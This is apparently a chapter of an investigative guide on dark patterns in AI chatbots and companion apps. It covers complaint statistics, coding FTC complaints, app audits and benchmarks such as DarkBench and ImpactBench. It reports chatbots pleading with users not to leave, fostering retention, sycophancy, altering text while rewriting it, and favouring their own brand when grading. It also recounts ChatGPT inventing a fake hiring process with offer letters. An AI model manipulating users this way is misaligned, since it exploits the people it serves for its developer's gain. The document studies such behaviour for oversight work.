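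Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance. A standard check uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is √(1/30 − 1/120 + 1/40 − 1/400), or about 0.22. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.6 to 3.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the product had drawn only 12 complaints, three of them about cancelling, the ratio would still be 2.5, but the interval would be 0.9 to 7.0, too wide to support a conclusion.

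The comparison products should all sell subscriptions, because a free chatbot draws few complaints about cancelling and would make any paid one look bad. The complaints should also cover the same months. If a regulator releases only the newest 200 for each company, they might cover a few weeks for a large company and several years for a small one. If every company in the comparison makes cancelling difficult, the ratio will be close to 1 for all of them, so the method will miss a bad practice that the whole industry shares.

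### Publicity and campaigns

The ratio can also change while the cancellation process stays the same. The table continues the invented example, keeping the comparison products at 10%.

| What happens | Complaints about cancelling | All complaints about the product | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 120 | 2.5 |
| A news story prompts 30 more people to complain about cancelling | 60 | 150 | 4.0 |
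| A campaign adds 180 complaints about the removal of a popular model | 30 | 300 | 1.0 |
| The company fixes faults that had caused 45 other complaints | 30 | 75 | 4.0 |

The campaign is the most worrying case for an investigator because it hides the problem completely. The same 30 people can't cancel, but their complaints are now an ordinary share of a much larger total. The last row is unfair to the company because improving the rest of the product makes its record on cancelling look worse.

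Something like the campaign may have affected the real files. At least four complaints in the file that FedScoop published object to OpenAI's removal of older models in August 2025. Nothing in them shows that anyone organised the complaints, and a change that affects many users on the same day can produce a burst by itself. A burst would have the same effect on the ratio whether or not anyone organised it.

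Investigators can plot complaints by week, mark the dates of news stories and product changes, and recalculate the ratio using only complaints from before a story appeared. They can also exclude complaints about the campaign's subject from every product's total. In the example, removing the 180 complaints about the model restores the ratio to 2.5, provided the comparison products had no complaints on that subject.

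Near-identical complaints may come from one person filing repeatedly, who should count once, or from many people using the same template. Templated complaints can still be true, since people who really can't cancel may copy wording that seems to work. But they aren't independent of each other, and the confidence interval assumes that they are. When names have been removed, analysts often can't tell one person from many, so it is safest to report the ratio with and without the duplicates.

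A second source, such as app-store reviews, is also a useful check. If reviews from before the news story already contained an unusually large share of complaints about cancelling, the story can't be the whole explanation.

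## Sorting complaints into dark patterns, poor design and faults

Before investigators can count complaints about a dark pattern, they have to decide which complaints describe one. This is often hard because people report what went wrong but seldom know why. A cancel button could be missing because the company deliberately hid it, the menu is poorly designed or the page failed to load.

### The ChIPS dataset

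The main published attempt to sort chatbot complaints this way is *In search of dark patterns in chatbots* by Traubinger, Heil and colleagues (2024). They wanted to use users' reports of bad experiences to find out whether dark patterns from websites had reached chatbots. They found no well-known collection of such reports, so they built one of 69 complaints, called ChIPS ("Chatbot Interactions for a Dark Patterns Search").

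Researchers from Chemnitz in Germany and La Plata in Argentina presented the work in Oslo in November 2023. The Chemnitz group's note, Distributed and Self-organizing Systems' *CONVERSATIONS ’23 Workshop* (2023), describes the subject as customer service chatbots, so the results are weak evidence about companion apps or general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Balliu's thesis lists three web sources for the complaints: relevant Reddit forums, the "Hall of Shame" on Brignull's deceptive.design site, and the CFPB's complaint database. Two coders sorted the complaints into 16 established dark patterns, possible new dark patterns, usability smells, and those that were neither dark patterns nor usability smells.

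The researchers found five of the established patterns. According to Balliu, five cases involved obstruction, two forced action, one confirmshaming, and one or two each nagging and hard-to-cancel flows. The total is 10 to 12 cases, or about one complaint in six. The confirmshaming case was a chatbot for Modern Milkman, a milk delivery service. When people tried to cancel, it gave them statistics about plastic waste and urged them to keep up the fight against it. The researchers defined no new patterns specific to chatbots.

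Traubinger and colleagues concluded that most of the bad experiences came from chatbot defects, users' high expectations or unintuitive interactions. This seems a safe conclusion for customer service chatbots of that period. Including the Hall of Shame, which exists to collect dark patterns, should have made them look more common, but they were still a minority. The figure of one in six is less meaningful because it depends on how many complaints the team took from each source.

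The coders could not decide on 24 of the 69 complaints, because the users' descriptions didn't show whether the company had acted intentionally. Balliu is right that this problem deserved more attention. The share of complaints classed as dark patterns would stay at about one in six if none of the 24 qualified, but would rise to about half if all of them did.

Much of this uncertainty arises because Traubinger and colleagues define dark patterns as intentionally deceptive designs. Under a definition that doesn't require intent, coders could probably classify some of the 24, but they still couldn't classify complaints that give too few facts.

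### Cleaning the file

The FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a set of complaints about AI companies that FedScoop obtained, is good practice material because nobody has cleaned the data. Coders should number every record, keep the original file, and write down why they remove any record.

Duplicates are the easiest to remove, although they don't always match exactly. A long complaint accusing the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek of secretly tagging users appears twice, and one copy has an extra paragraph at the end. Software that looks for identical records would miss this duplicate. Coders should keep the fuller copy and count the complaint once.

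Many other records concern a company other than the one they are filed under. Most of the complaints filed under xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, are about fake cryptocurrencies with names such as XAI15B. The victims lost money, but xAI's product was not involved. Another complaint describes a hard-to-cancel subscription to a service for gaining Instagram followers. A business paid $99 a month, the price rose to $149 and then $299 without notice, and there was no way to cancel. The service's only apparent link to DeepSeek is that the complainant gave its name as "UpGrow DeepSeek R1".

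Some complaints may name the wrong company. One person complained that xAI sends marketing emails with no way to opt out, but many impostors use xAI's name, so the emails may not have come from the company. Coders should keep the record and mark the provider as unconfirmed.

Complaints that only state an opinion can also be excluded. One person asked the FTC to ban Chinese AI because it takes work from American companies, and described no experience with a product. Records whose text the FTC has withheld entirely can't be coded, but their number belongs in the results because any of them could have described a dark pattern.

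### Writing the codebook

A codebook is the set of written rules for assigning complaints to categories. The 37 patterns that Joshi and colleagues collected for CDT are a current starting list, but hard-to-cancel subscriptions need to be added. With a few hundred complaints, most of these labels would apply to one complaint or none, so it is better to use a few broad labels and note the specific pattern in a separate column.

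| Label | Use it when | Don't use it when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagging | The user refused and the request came back | The user disliked a single request |
| Obstruction | The user tried to do something and the company hid, lengthened or blocked the steps | The user expected trouble but didn't try |
| Forced action | The user had to do something unnecessary to get what they came for | The demand was an openly stated price |
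| Sneaking | The company hid or delayed information that mattered to a decision | The user could easily see it before deciding |
| Other dark pattern | A pattern on CDT's list fits better | The only reason is that the user was angry |
| Usability smell | The product works as built but frustrates people, and the provider gains nothing | The provider profits from the frustration |
| Fault | The product fails to do what its makers built it to do | The failure affects only people who are trying to leave |
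| Unmet expectation | The product works, but the user hoped for more | The company promised what the user expected |
| Cannot tell | The record lacks the facts needed to choose | The only missing fact is the company's intent |

The last row deals with the problem in ChIPS. Coders record what happened, who gained from it, and what innocent explanation might account for it. They leave judgments about intent to whoever tests the product.

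They should also grade how much support each complaint offers. Three grades are enough: a bare claim, a detailed account with dates or steps, and an account that cites a source others can check, such as a published policy. Otherwise a one-line accusation and a careful timeline would look the same in the results.

A complaint's label should describe what happened, not the complainant's theory about why. One ChatGPT subscriber deleted their account by accident, asked for it back, and suspected that OpenAI refused in order to punish them for asking awkward questions. Refusing to restore a deleted account isn't a dark pattern on its own, since many people would be alarmed if a company could easily restore what they had deleted. It may be a sign of poor design if the deletion screen gave too little warning.

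A complaint can have more than one label. Another subscriber reported that OpenAI's coding tool did not recognise their paid plan. Support staff suggested creating an API key, a code that gives software access to the model, but allegedly didn't mention that usage through the key costs extra. The failure to recognise the plan is a fault, and the failure to mention the extra cost may be sneaking. The subscriber noticed in time and didn't report being charged extra.

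### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the complaints separately, after practising on a small batch that won't count towards the results. Suppose each person reads 100 invented complaints and decides which ones describe obstruction.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
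| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 complaints, but they would often agree on "no" even if they were guessing, because most complaints aren't about obstruction. If they guessed at the rates in the table, both would say yes to 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, of the complaints and no to 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, so they would agree 65% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

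κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.57 counts as moderate. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 complaints, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.77.

This level of agreement is too low to publish a single percentage with any confidence. The first coder would report that 25% of complaints concern obstruction, and the second would report 20%. They agreed on only half of the 30 complaints that at least one of them marked as obstruction.

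Kappa also falls sharply when a label is rare. Suppose the coders again disagreed on 15 complaints, in the same way, but both said yes to only 2 and no to 83. They would still agree on 85%, but kappa would be 0.13. Some of the patterns in ChIPS appeared once or twice, so a kappa for any of them would mean very little. Listing the disputed complaints is more informative for rare labels.

The disagreements often have a common cause. In this example, the first coder might count any complaint that mentions trouble cancelling, while the second counts only those that describe an attempt to cancel. The coders should discuss the 15 disputed complaints, rewrite the rule and then code a fresh batch. If they recoded the old batch, kappa would rise partly because they remembered the discussion.

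A third person can settle any remaining disputes, ideally without knowing who chose which label. The published kappa should be calculated from the labels chosen before the discussion, and those labels should stay in the dataset so that readers can see which cases were close. A high kappa shows only that the coders applied the rules in the same way. Both could still be wrong, for example if they treat every broken billing page as deliberate.

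### Eight records from the FTC file

The records below show how the codebook applies to real complaints. Most date from summer 2025 and describe the products as they were then. The selection covers a range of problems, so the mix of labels does not show how common each one is.

| Complaint | Label and support | Reason for the label | What remains unproven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI has made cancelling impossible, and any button is deeply hidden | Obstruction, bare claim | The user apparently looked for a way to cancel and found none | Which pages they tried and who takes the payment |
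| A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, but the website doesn't recognise their email or phone number and the iPhone app won't let them cancel | Obstruction, detailed account | They tried several routes, and the charges continue | Whether the account is under another email address |
| Documents made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, became inaccessible when the subscription ended | Forced action, detailed account | The user has to pay again to reach their own work, and says nobody warned them | Whether an export worked, and what notice OpenAI gave |
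| A plan sold as unlimited turned out to have a limit of 100 GPT-4 messages a week | Sneaking, detailed account | Buyers would want to know about the limit, and the user found it only after paying | What the sales page and checkout showed on the day of purchase |
| Older models disappeared from the $20 plan and remained available on the $200 plan | Unmet expectation, detailed account | OpenAI changed what the plan included, which alone isn't a trick | What notice users got, and how OpenAI promoted the dearer plan |
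| ChatGPT's instructions led to the wiping of external drives | Fault, detailed account | OpenAI gains nothing from the loss | What the user asked for, and which command they ran |
| DeepSeek's chatbot promised "No logs", although the company's privacy policy allows it to collect chat history | Sneaking, cites a public document | The promise could persuade someone to share more than they otherwise would | How often the chatbot makes this promise |
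| A site with "openai" in its address offered paid work reviewing hotels, then demanded deposits | Excluded as a third-party scam | Someone else used OpenAI's name | Who ran the site |

The two complaints about cancelling should get the same label but be handled differently. The bare claim adds to the count but gives a tester almost nothing to check. A tester can check the detailed account by signing up in the phone app and then trying to manage the subscription on the website. The problem it describes could plausibly have an innocent cause, since people forget which email address they used and some sign-in services hide the real address from the company. It would be a usability smell if OpenAI offered another way to find the account, and obstruction if OpenAI offered none and kept taking the money.

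The complaint about locked documents may be an example of Payment to Avoid Negative Consequences, a pattern on CDT's list that Joshi and colleagues had not yet observed in a chatbot. OpenAI could answer that people who stop paying expect to lose paid features. That is a good reason for turning off the editor, but a weak one for preventing people from reading or downloading what they have already written. The removal test for forced action excludes openly stated prices, so the classification depends largely on whether OpenAI told the user about the lock in advance.

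Several other people complained about limits. One Plus subscriber described a limit of 40 messages every three hours, which they said OpenAI added after they had subscribed. A subscriber to the $200 plan reported a 12-hour lockout on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5. These accounts may differ because the limits applied to different models or dates. Coders should note whether the person describes a limit that existed at the time of sale or one that came later, because the two call for different evidence.

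Coders are most likely to disagree about how to label the removal of older models. Some complainants called it a bait and switch, and CDT has a pattern with that name. But companies often withdraw products, and according to another complaint in the file, paying users could choose GPT-4o again within five days. The stronger argument for a dark pattern is the same complainant's claim that an on-screen message invited people to upgrade to the $200 plan to get the old models back. The label should change if OpenAI removed the models in order to sell them back to people who depended on them, but the complaints can't establish whether it did.

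In the fake job case, the victim listed deposits totaling 8,571, presumably in dollars. The complaint is one of the most detailed accounts of financial harm in the file, but it contains no information about how OpenAI designs ChatGPT. It should go to fraud investigators.

### Why a chatbot's confession is not evidence

Several people cite the chatbot's own words as proof. The subscriber who lost their account wrote that ChatGPT had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings and had used the phrases "manipulate users" and "lie to users". Another complainant accused OpenAI of stealing their ideas and said three versions of ChatGPT had independently confirmed it.

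A language model writes replies that fit the conversation, so if a user keeps pressing for an admission, it may produce one. The model normally has no access to the company's databases, training records or internal decisions, so its reply can't show whether the company respected someone's opt-out. Answers from three versions of ChatGPT aren't independent evidence either, because the same company trained all three and the same person questioned them.

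According to one complaint in the FTC file, ChatGPT told a job seeker in May 2025 that hiring teams had noticed their background. It then sent updates on the supposed hiring process for three months and produced two offer letters, with salaries of $96,500 and $122,000, for jobs that did not exist. A model that can invent a hiring process in such detail can easily invent an account of how its company handles data.

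Investigators can check a chatbot's confession by starting new chats and varying the question. They might ask neutrally whether the company trains on the data of people who opted out, then ask in a way that assumes it does, then in a way that assumes it doesn't. If the answer changes with the wording, it isn't evidence about the company. A consistent answer wouldn't prove much either, since the model may be repeating what it learned from public documents.

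A chatbot's words are good evidence when the complaint is about those words. In the DeepSeek case, the complaint is that the chatbot promised privacy. A genuine transcript would prove that it did, and anyone could compare that promise with the privacy policy without relying on the chatbot for facts. The same applies to Meta AI's promise to keep a secret. A false confession may itself be worth recording as a fault, because it can frighten people and lead them to pursue the wrong problem.

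A message from the company's staff is stronger evidence, but coders still have to check what the staff wrote. One complainant quoted an email from OpenAI's support team as an admission that the company deliberately misleads people. In the quoted passage, the team said only that safety requirements and technical limits shape ChatGPT's answers, which is ordinary and publicly known.

### Complaints written with AI

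Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write roughly 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies. They compared word use across hundreds of thousands of complaints, a method that can estimate the share for a whole collection but can't show whether AI helped write a particular complaint. Shin and Kim ran a detection tool over more than 820,000 complaints to the CFPB and found that those likely to involve AI were more likely to get relief from the company. Their experiments suggested that this was at least partly because the writing was clearer and more persuasive.

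AI drafting makes a complaint's wording less useful to coders, though it doesn't make the complaint false and may help people who find formal English difficult. Two long letters in the FTC file object to the removal of GPT-4o in nearly the same terms, with the same headings and list of laws. One contains a link tagged as coming from ChatGPT. The other gives the subscription's start date as 29 February 2025, which didn't exist. These are signs of AI drafting or a shared template, although people also mistype dates and copy links.

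The two letters seem to come from different people, because one writer used the free version and the other was a paying subscriber in Singapore with about 6,500 conversations. Software that merges similar texts might treat them as one complaint, so coders should compare facts such as dates, amounts and plans before removing a suspected duplicate. If the facts differ, they should count two complainants.

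Both letters also cite an FTC report on dark patterns, although the main complaint in both is the loss of a model. An AI tool may well have supplied the reference. A keyword search for "dark pattern" would find these letters but miss a complaint from someone who couldn't find the cancel button, which is another reason to label complaints by the events they describe rather than the words they use.

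### Sorting complaints with software

Reading 200 complaints by hand takes a few days, but reading tens of thousands isn't practical. Existing tools for detecting dark patterns are of limited help because most were trained on data other than complaints.

In 2022, Yada and colleagues published a dataset that combined dark-pattern texts Mathur and colleagues had collected from shopping sites with ordinary text from the same sites. Their best model classified 97.5% of the texts correctly. But it was trained on text that shops display, such as a warning that only two items are left. Complaints such as "I was charged again after I cancelled" don't quote an interface, so the model's accuracy on shop text doesn't show how well it would classify them.

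More recent work has looked at conversations. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate the user, persuade them or simply help. Human annotators then marked which conversations were manipulative and which tactics appeared. Small models trained on these labels detected manipulation about as well as a much larger general model without that training, but the researchers judged none of them reliable enough for real oversight. Current models are considerably stronger, so that judgment may be out of date. The study also tested detection in transcripts, whereas a complaint is usually one person's summary of what happened.

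No published study seems to have tested language models on complaints about dark patterns in chatbots. A current model can follow a codebook like the one above, but someone should check its coding. It should quote the words that support each label, and it must be allowed to answer "cannot tell". Even a stronger model cannot recover information missing from a complaint, such as how a truncated sentence ended or who took the payment.

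An investigator shouldn't rely only on a company's own model to sort complaints about that company, such as OpenAI's model for complaints about OpenAI. Complaints are also written by strangers, and a few may contain instructions that the model could follow as if they came from the investigator. Running a second company's model on the same complaints and comparing the labels would help with both problems.

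### Correcting the totals

A fairly accurate classifier can still give a misleading total when dark patterns are uncommon among the complaints. Suppose software processes 1,000 complaints and flags 120 (12%) as describing a dark pattern. In tests against hand-coded complaints, it flagged 80% of those that described one (its sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

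The flagged complaints are a mixture of real cases and false alarms. If *p* is the true share, then

0.12 = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. The table shows the corresponding numbers of complaints.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark pattern | 75 | 19 | 93 |
| Something else | 45 | 861 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 120 flagged complaints are real cases, so the classifier's precision is about 62%. False alarms outnumber missed cases because far more complaints are about other things. Totals differ slightly because of rounding.

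The correction improves the total but can't identify which 45 complaints are the false alarms. A person has to read the flagged complaints before anyone uses them against a company. A random sample of the unflagged complaints is also worth reading. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about four missed cases, which might reveal a kind of complaint that the software doesn't recognise.

The corrected share is sensitive to the specificity. If specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the share of dark patterns would be about 3%. At 88%, false alarms alone could account for every flagged complaint. If an investigator measured the 95% on 200 hand-coded complaints that weren't about dark patterns, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. That uncertainty alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 13%. The hand-coded sample should therefore include plenty of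 ordinary complaints. It should also come from the same file, because error rates from bank complaints may not apply to chatbots.

Classification errors also distort comparisons between companies. In the earlier invented example, 25% of complaints about one product concerned cancelling, compared with 10% for similar products, a ratio of 2.5. If the software had the same error rates for all of them, it would flag 23.75% and 12.5%, and the ratio would fall to 1.9, understating the real difference. If error rates differed between companies, for example because one company's customers often threaten to cancel while complaining about something else, the ratio could be too high or too low. Investigators should therefore hand-code a sample of complaints for each company and correct each share before calculating the ratio.

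## Checking a complaint against the product

A complaint is one person's account of what a product did on one day. To find out whether the same thing happens to other users, an investigator has to turn that account into a test that others can repeat.

### From a complaint to a test

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber in the FTC's file could neither sign in to the website nor cancel in the iPhone app. A testable version of that complaint is "Someone who buys Plus in the iPhone app can't sign in to the website with the same details and can't find a way to cancel in the app." If a tester signs in at the first attempt, the sign-in part of the claim is wrong, at least under the conditions she used.

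1. Write down the claim, and decide in advance which results would confirm or refute it.
2. Fix the conditions. Record the plan, who takes the payment, the age of the account, the country and language, the device, the app version and the date. For a chatbot's reply, add the model's name and any saved memories or instructions. Match the complaint wherever it gives details, and mark the rest as guesses.
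3. Write a script with every button to press and the exact words to type.
4. Start with a new account on a reset device, because old purchases, saved memories or an earlier refusal could change what appears. If the complaint depends on an account's history, recreate that history.
5. Record the whole screen in one take, including failed attempts. Keep the original video, the chat, the emails and the receipts.
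6. Repeat the test with nothing changed, then change one condition at a time. Have a second person follow the script without help.

The country matters because a company may show a cancel button only where the law requires one. The date matters because products change quickly, and a test today would use a different version of ChatGPT from the one people complained about in 2025. If the tester can't reproduce the problem, the company may have fixed it, or the complaint may have depended on a detail nobody recorded. The result is then "not reproduced under these conditions", which doesn't mean the complaint was false.

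### Few walkthroughs for a bill, many runs for a reply

A billing system follows fixed rules, so two people with the same kind of account and the same app version should see the same pages. A few recorded walkthroughs are usually enough to confirm that a cancel button is missing. The main exception is A/B testing. If a company shows a harder cancellation process to half of its customers, there is a one in eight chance that three new accounts would all miss it. Testers should therefore use several accounts instead of repeating the walkthrough on one.

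A language model's replies vary, so testing them takes many runs. Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with users to stay in 10% of farewells. A tester who says goodbye ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing no plea, so ten goodbyes without one are weak evidence that the chatbot never pleads.

The useful result is a rate reported with the number of runs. Six pleas in 20 conversations is a rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues used 200 conversations per app, so the interval for Replika's 31% is narrower, at about 25% to 38%. Certifying that a company complies with a limit is harder and needs a separate calculation.

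Testers should start each run in a new chat with the memory feature off, or earlier goodbyes may influence later ones. They should also vary the wording, since a rate for "bye, I'm off to bed" may not hold for "I have to go now".

### An audit of five companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* is the best published example of inspecting whole products. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, released the audit in May 2026. They listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let people customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

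For each app, one researcher followed a script and recorded the screen. The phones were factory-reset Google Pixels, and the accounts could not be traced to anyone on the team. The script had three rounds:

- opening the app for the first time, making an account and creating a character
- using everything available without paying, including every setting and shop
- buying a little in-app currency and then a subscription, trying the paid features, and following the steps to cancel

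The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, and recorded any notifications that arrived.

The whole team annotated the first round to learn the method. Two people then annotated each app's later rounds independently and met to compare notes. Annotators answered plain questions from a template, such as whether a screen left out necessary information or made one button more prominent than another. They counted designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

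The team recorded 276 dark patterns and disagreed about 23 of them. Missing, unclear, late, false or misleading information accounted for 87 of the 276. Another 100 concerned the choices on offer, and just over half of those presented the choices unequally, for example with a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X". The remaining 89 fitted neither group.

Many of the designs were used to sell subscriptions. Paradot told users that it was creating memories, but showed an upgrade pitch first to anyone who clicked to see them. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page, so people who collected them were likely to see the prices every day. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert each time the user opened a chat. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens, which the nagging test would count as an off switch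 that exists but is hard to use.

Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu all lacked clear information on how to unsubscribe. The researchers went through the cancellation steps but did not report how many there were, so the audit does not establish whether cancelling was a long process. An exit map of each app would show the number of steps.

The team also sent each character one message announcing that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go, while Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's described itself walking away, and Paradot's replied with a picture and no text. Because the team sent only one such message per app, the replies show what a new user might see but not how often.

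All five apps had their own currency, which makes it harder to see what something costs in real money. Leftover coins also give people a reason to come back and spend more. Linky let users gamble its currency on randomly drawn cards, and both Linky and Paradot gave users coins for turning on notifications. In Paradot's shop, white skin tones for characters cost more than any others.

Replika had the most annotations, 63, and Nomi the fewest, 50, but these totals are hard to compare because a vague label counts as much as a gambling game, and an app with more screens gives annotators more to find. The audit covered only Android apps in November 2025. It used one account per app, so it could have missed versions that the companies showed to other people.

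### Setting reviews beside the inspection

Rauh and colleagues then looked for signs of the same problems in 13,984 Google Play reviews from April 2025 to April 2026. They used only the 4,432 reviews with one to three stars to look for dark patterns and technical faults. For each kind of problem, they wrote an example review, used software to find the 20 most similar real reviews for each app, and counted how many actually described the problem.

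| App | Information patterns in the audit | Matching reviews, of 20 | Choice patterns in the audit | Matching reviews, of 20 | Reviews about faults, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | 26 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 15 |
| Linky | 14 | 7 | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 15 |
| Paradot | 18 | Too few to count | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| Nomi | 15 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 16 |

Rauh and colleagues see similar differences between the apps in both sources, but this holds only loosely for dark patterns. Paradot is lowest for choice patterns in both, while Replika had by far the most information patterns but slightly fewer matching reviews than Linky or HiWaifu. The software also picked the reviews most likely to match, so the review counts aren't rates.

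Reviews about technical faults were much easier to find. People know when an app crashes, but they may not notice manipulative design. The search probably also missed some complaints, as the researchers acknowledge, because its model reviews used academic terms such as "choice architecture". Searching for "can't cancel" or "charged again" would probably work better.

Positive reviews are even less reliable. Paradot displayed an advert for a scheme that paid people to post convincing testimonials about the app on social media, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Paradot was responsible for the scheme.

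Even so, the two kinds of evidence are more persuasive together than alone. The walkthrough found unclear information about unsubscribing from Linky, and a reviewer complained that "you can't cancel subscriptions". The review shows that the design documented in the recording troubled a real customer.

An investigator who starts from complaints should read them before writing the test script, so that the test covers the screens people complain about. The test should also cover the rest of the app, because users may never notice bad default settings. All five apps had some, such as public profiles or a paid chat model where a free one was available. If testers can't find something people complain about, they should next try other countries, older versions of the app and older accounts.

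*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) suggests that software can't yet replace the person doing the walkthrough. The AI agents it tested reliably detected patterns visible on a single screen. They did worst when they had to navigate several steps or notice that something was missing. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 54.8% for hidden information. Agents have improved since, but a tester should still check their work on a cancellation flow.

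### DarkBench

Benchmarks test the model's replies instead of the product around them. The best-known benchmark for dark patterns is *DarkBench*, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025. They wrote a description and example prompts for each of six categories of dark pattern, had language models generate more prompts, and reviewed the results. This produced 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once. Three of those models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then graded all the replies for dark patterns, including their own.

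The published headline rates match GPT-4o's grades. The table compares them with the other two graders' verdicts on the same replies. The last column gives GPT-4o's agreement with human coders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Category | What counts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it | 79% | 66% | 49% | 0.42 |
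| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 73% | 49% | 0.66 |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% | 50% | 56% | 0.96 |
| Anthropomorphization | Seeming to be a person | 35% | 40% | 18% | 0.69 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 19% | 15% | 0.44 |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to suit the user's beliefs | 13% | 8% | 4% | 0.73 |
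| Average | | 48% | 43% | 32% | 0.71 |

The average ranges from 32% to 48% depending on the grader. GPT-4o agreed with people least on sneaking, the most common pattern. Kran and colleagues also found signs of favouritism, as Gemini rated brand bias in its own model family more leniently than the other graders did.

With GPT-4o as the grader, rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The other three Claude models scored 32% to 36%, the three Gemini models 48% to 56%, the three GPT-4 models 48% to 55%, and the two Mistral models 56% and 59%. All three graders gave the Claude models the lowest rates, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

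Some of the benchmark's categories stretch the idea of a dark pattern. A model that writes an essay promoting starvation diets at a user's request is doing harm, but it isn't steering the user for its developer's benefit. The user retention category is meant to cover nagging, but a test with one prompt and one reply can't show a model repeating a request after the user refuses.

A table in the paper compares the benchmark with 16 established dark patterns and marks nine as "Not Covered". These nine include forced action, hidden costs, hidden subscriptions and hard-to-cancel services. A model could score a perfect 0% even if the app it runs in signs people up for a subscription without telling them, so a good score is no defence to a complaint about billing.

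These scores are now out of date. Liu, Jing and colleagues extended the test in *DarkBench+* (2026), covering 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models from 2025 or earlier. The average rate of dark patterns was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English, but the rate for the user retention category still exceeded 72% in both. The lower average doesn't show that models improved, because the categories and graders had changed. Nobody appears to have published results on either version for models from late 2026.

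### Simulated conversations

The closest thing to a current result comes from a different test, published in October 2026. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, following a persona and a few set moves, such as rejecting the model's advice on the third turn. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether a particular behaviour had occurred. The 809 behaviours, some desirable and some not, came from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks, which did not include DarkBench.

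| Model | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided undesirable behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |

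These totals cover everything from legal advice to creativity, so they don't measure dark patterns specifically. The most relevant item is whether a model avoids messages that invite the user to keep talking or come back. The models avoided them in only 1.7% of conversations. But the criterion doesn't require the user to have refused first, so it measures something closer to follow-up offers than to nagging. The simulated users were also trying to provoke failures, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates of how often failures occur in ordinary use.

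The grading was better than chance but far from conclusive. When the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, assessed 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. It matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases compared. Luna was also one of the ten models being graded, and it and Terra, a model from the same company, took the top two places. Those placings may be correct, but a grader from another company should check them.

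In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulator that had not been trained on real conversations failed to reproduce human mistakes and overestimated how accurate people were when working with AI. A simulated customer may likewise ask to cancel more clearly than a real one would, so a test may miss the confusion that prompted the complaint.

The method is still promising for detecting nagging, because the simulated user's scripted moves could include a refusal. The user could turn down an upgrade on the second turn and say goodbye on the fourth, and the judge could count the requests that follow. Testers would have to run this in the actual app, though, because ImpactBench tests the models directly, without the companies' interfaces, memory features or billing pages.

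### Warnings during a chat

Some of the same researchers have tried to detect dark patterns during a conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that puts an animated dog beside the chat. A separate language model checks each reply, and the dog barks if the model detects any of five DarkBench categories. The prototype leaves out the remaining category, user retention, which is the closest to pleas and hooks.

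The experiment, published in August 2026, had 150 American participants in five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use ten dark patterns at set points. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. The table shows how often participants did what the chatbot steered them to do.

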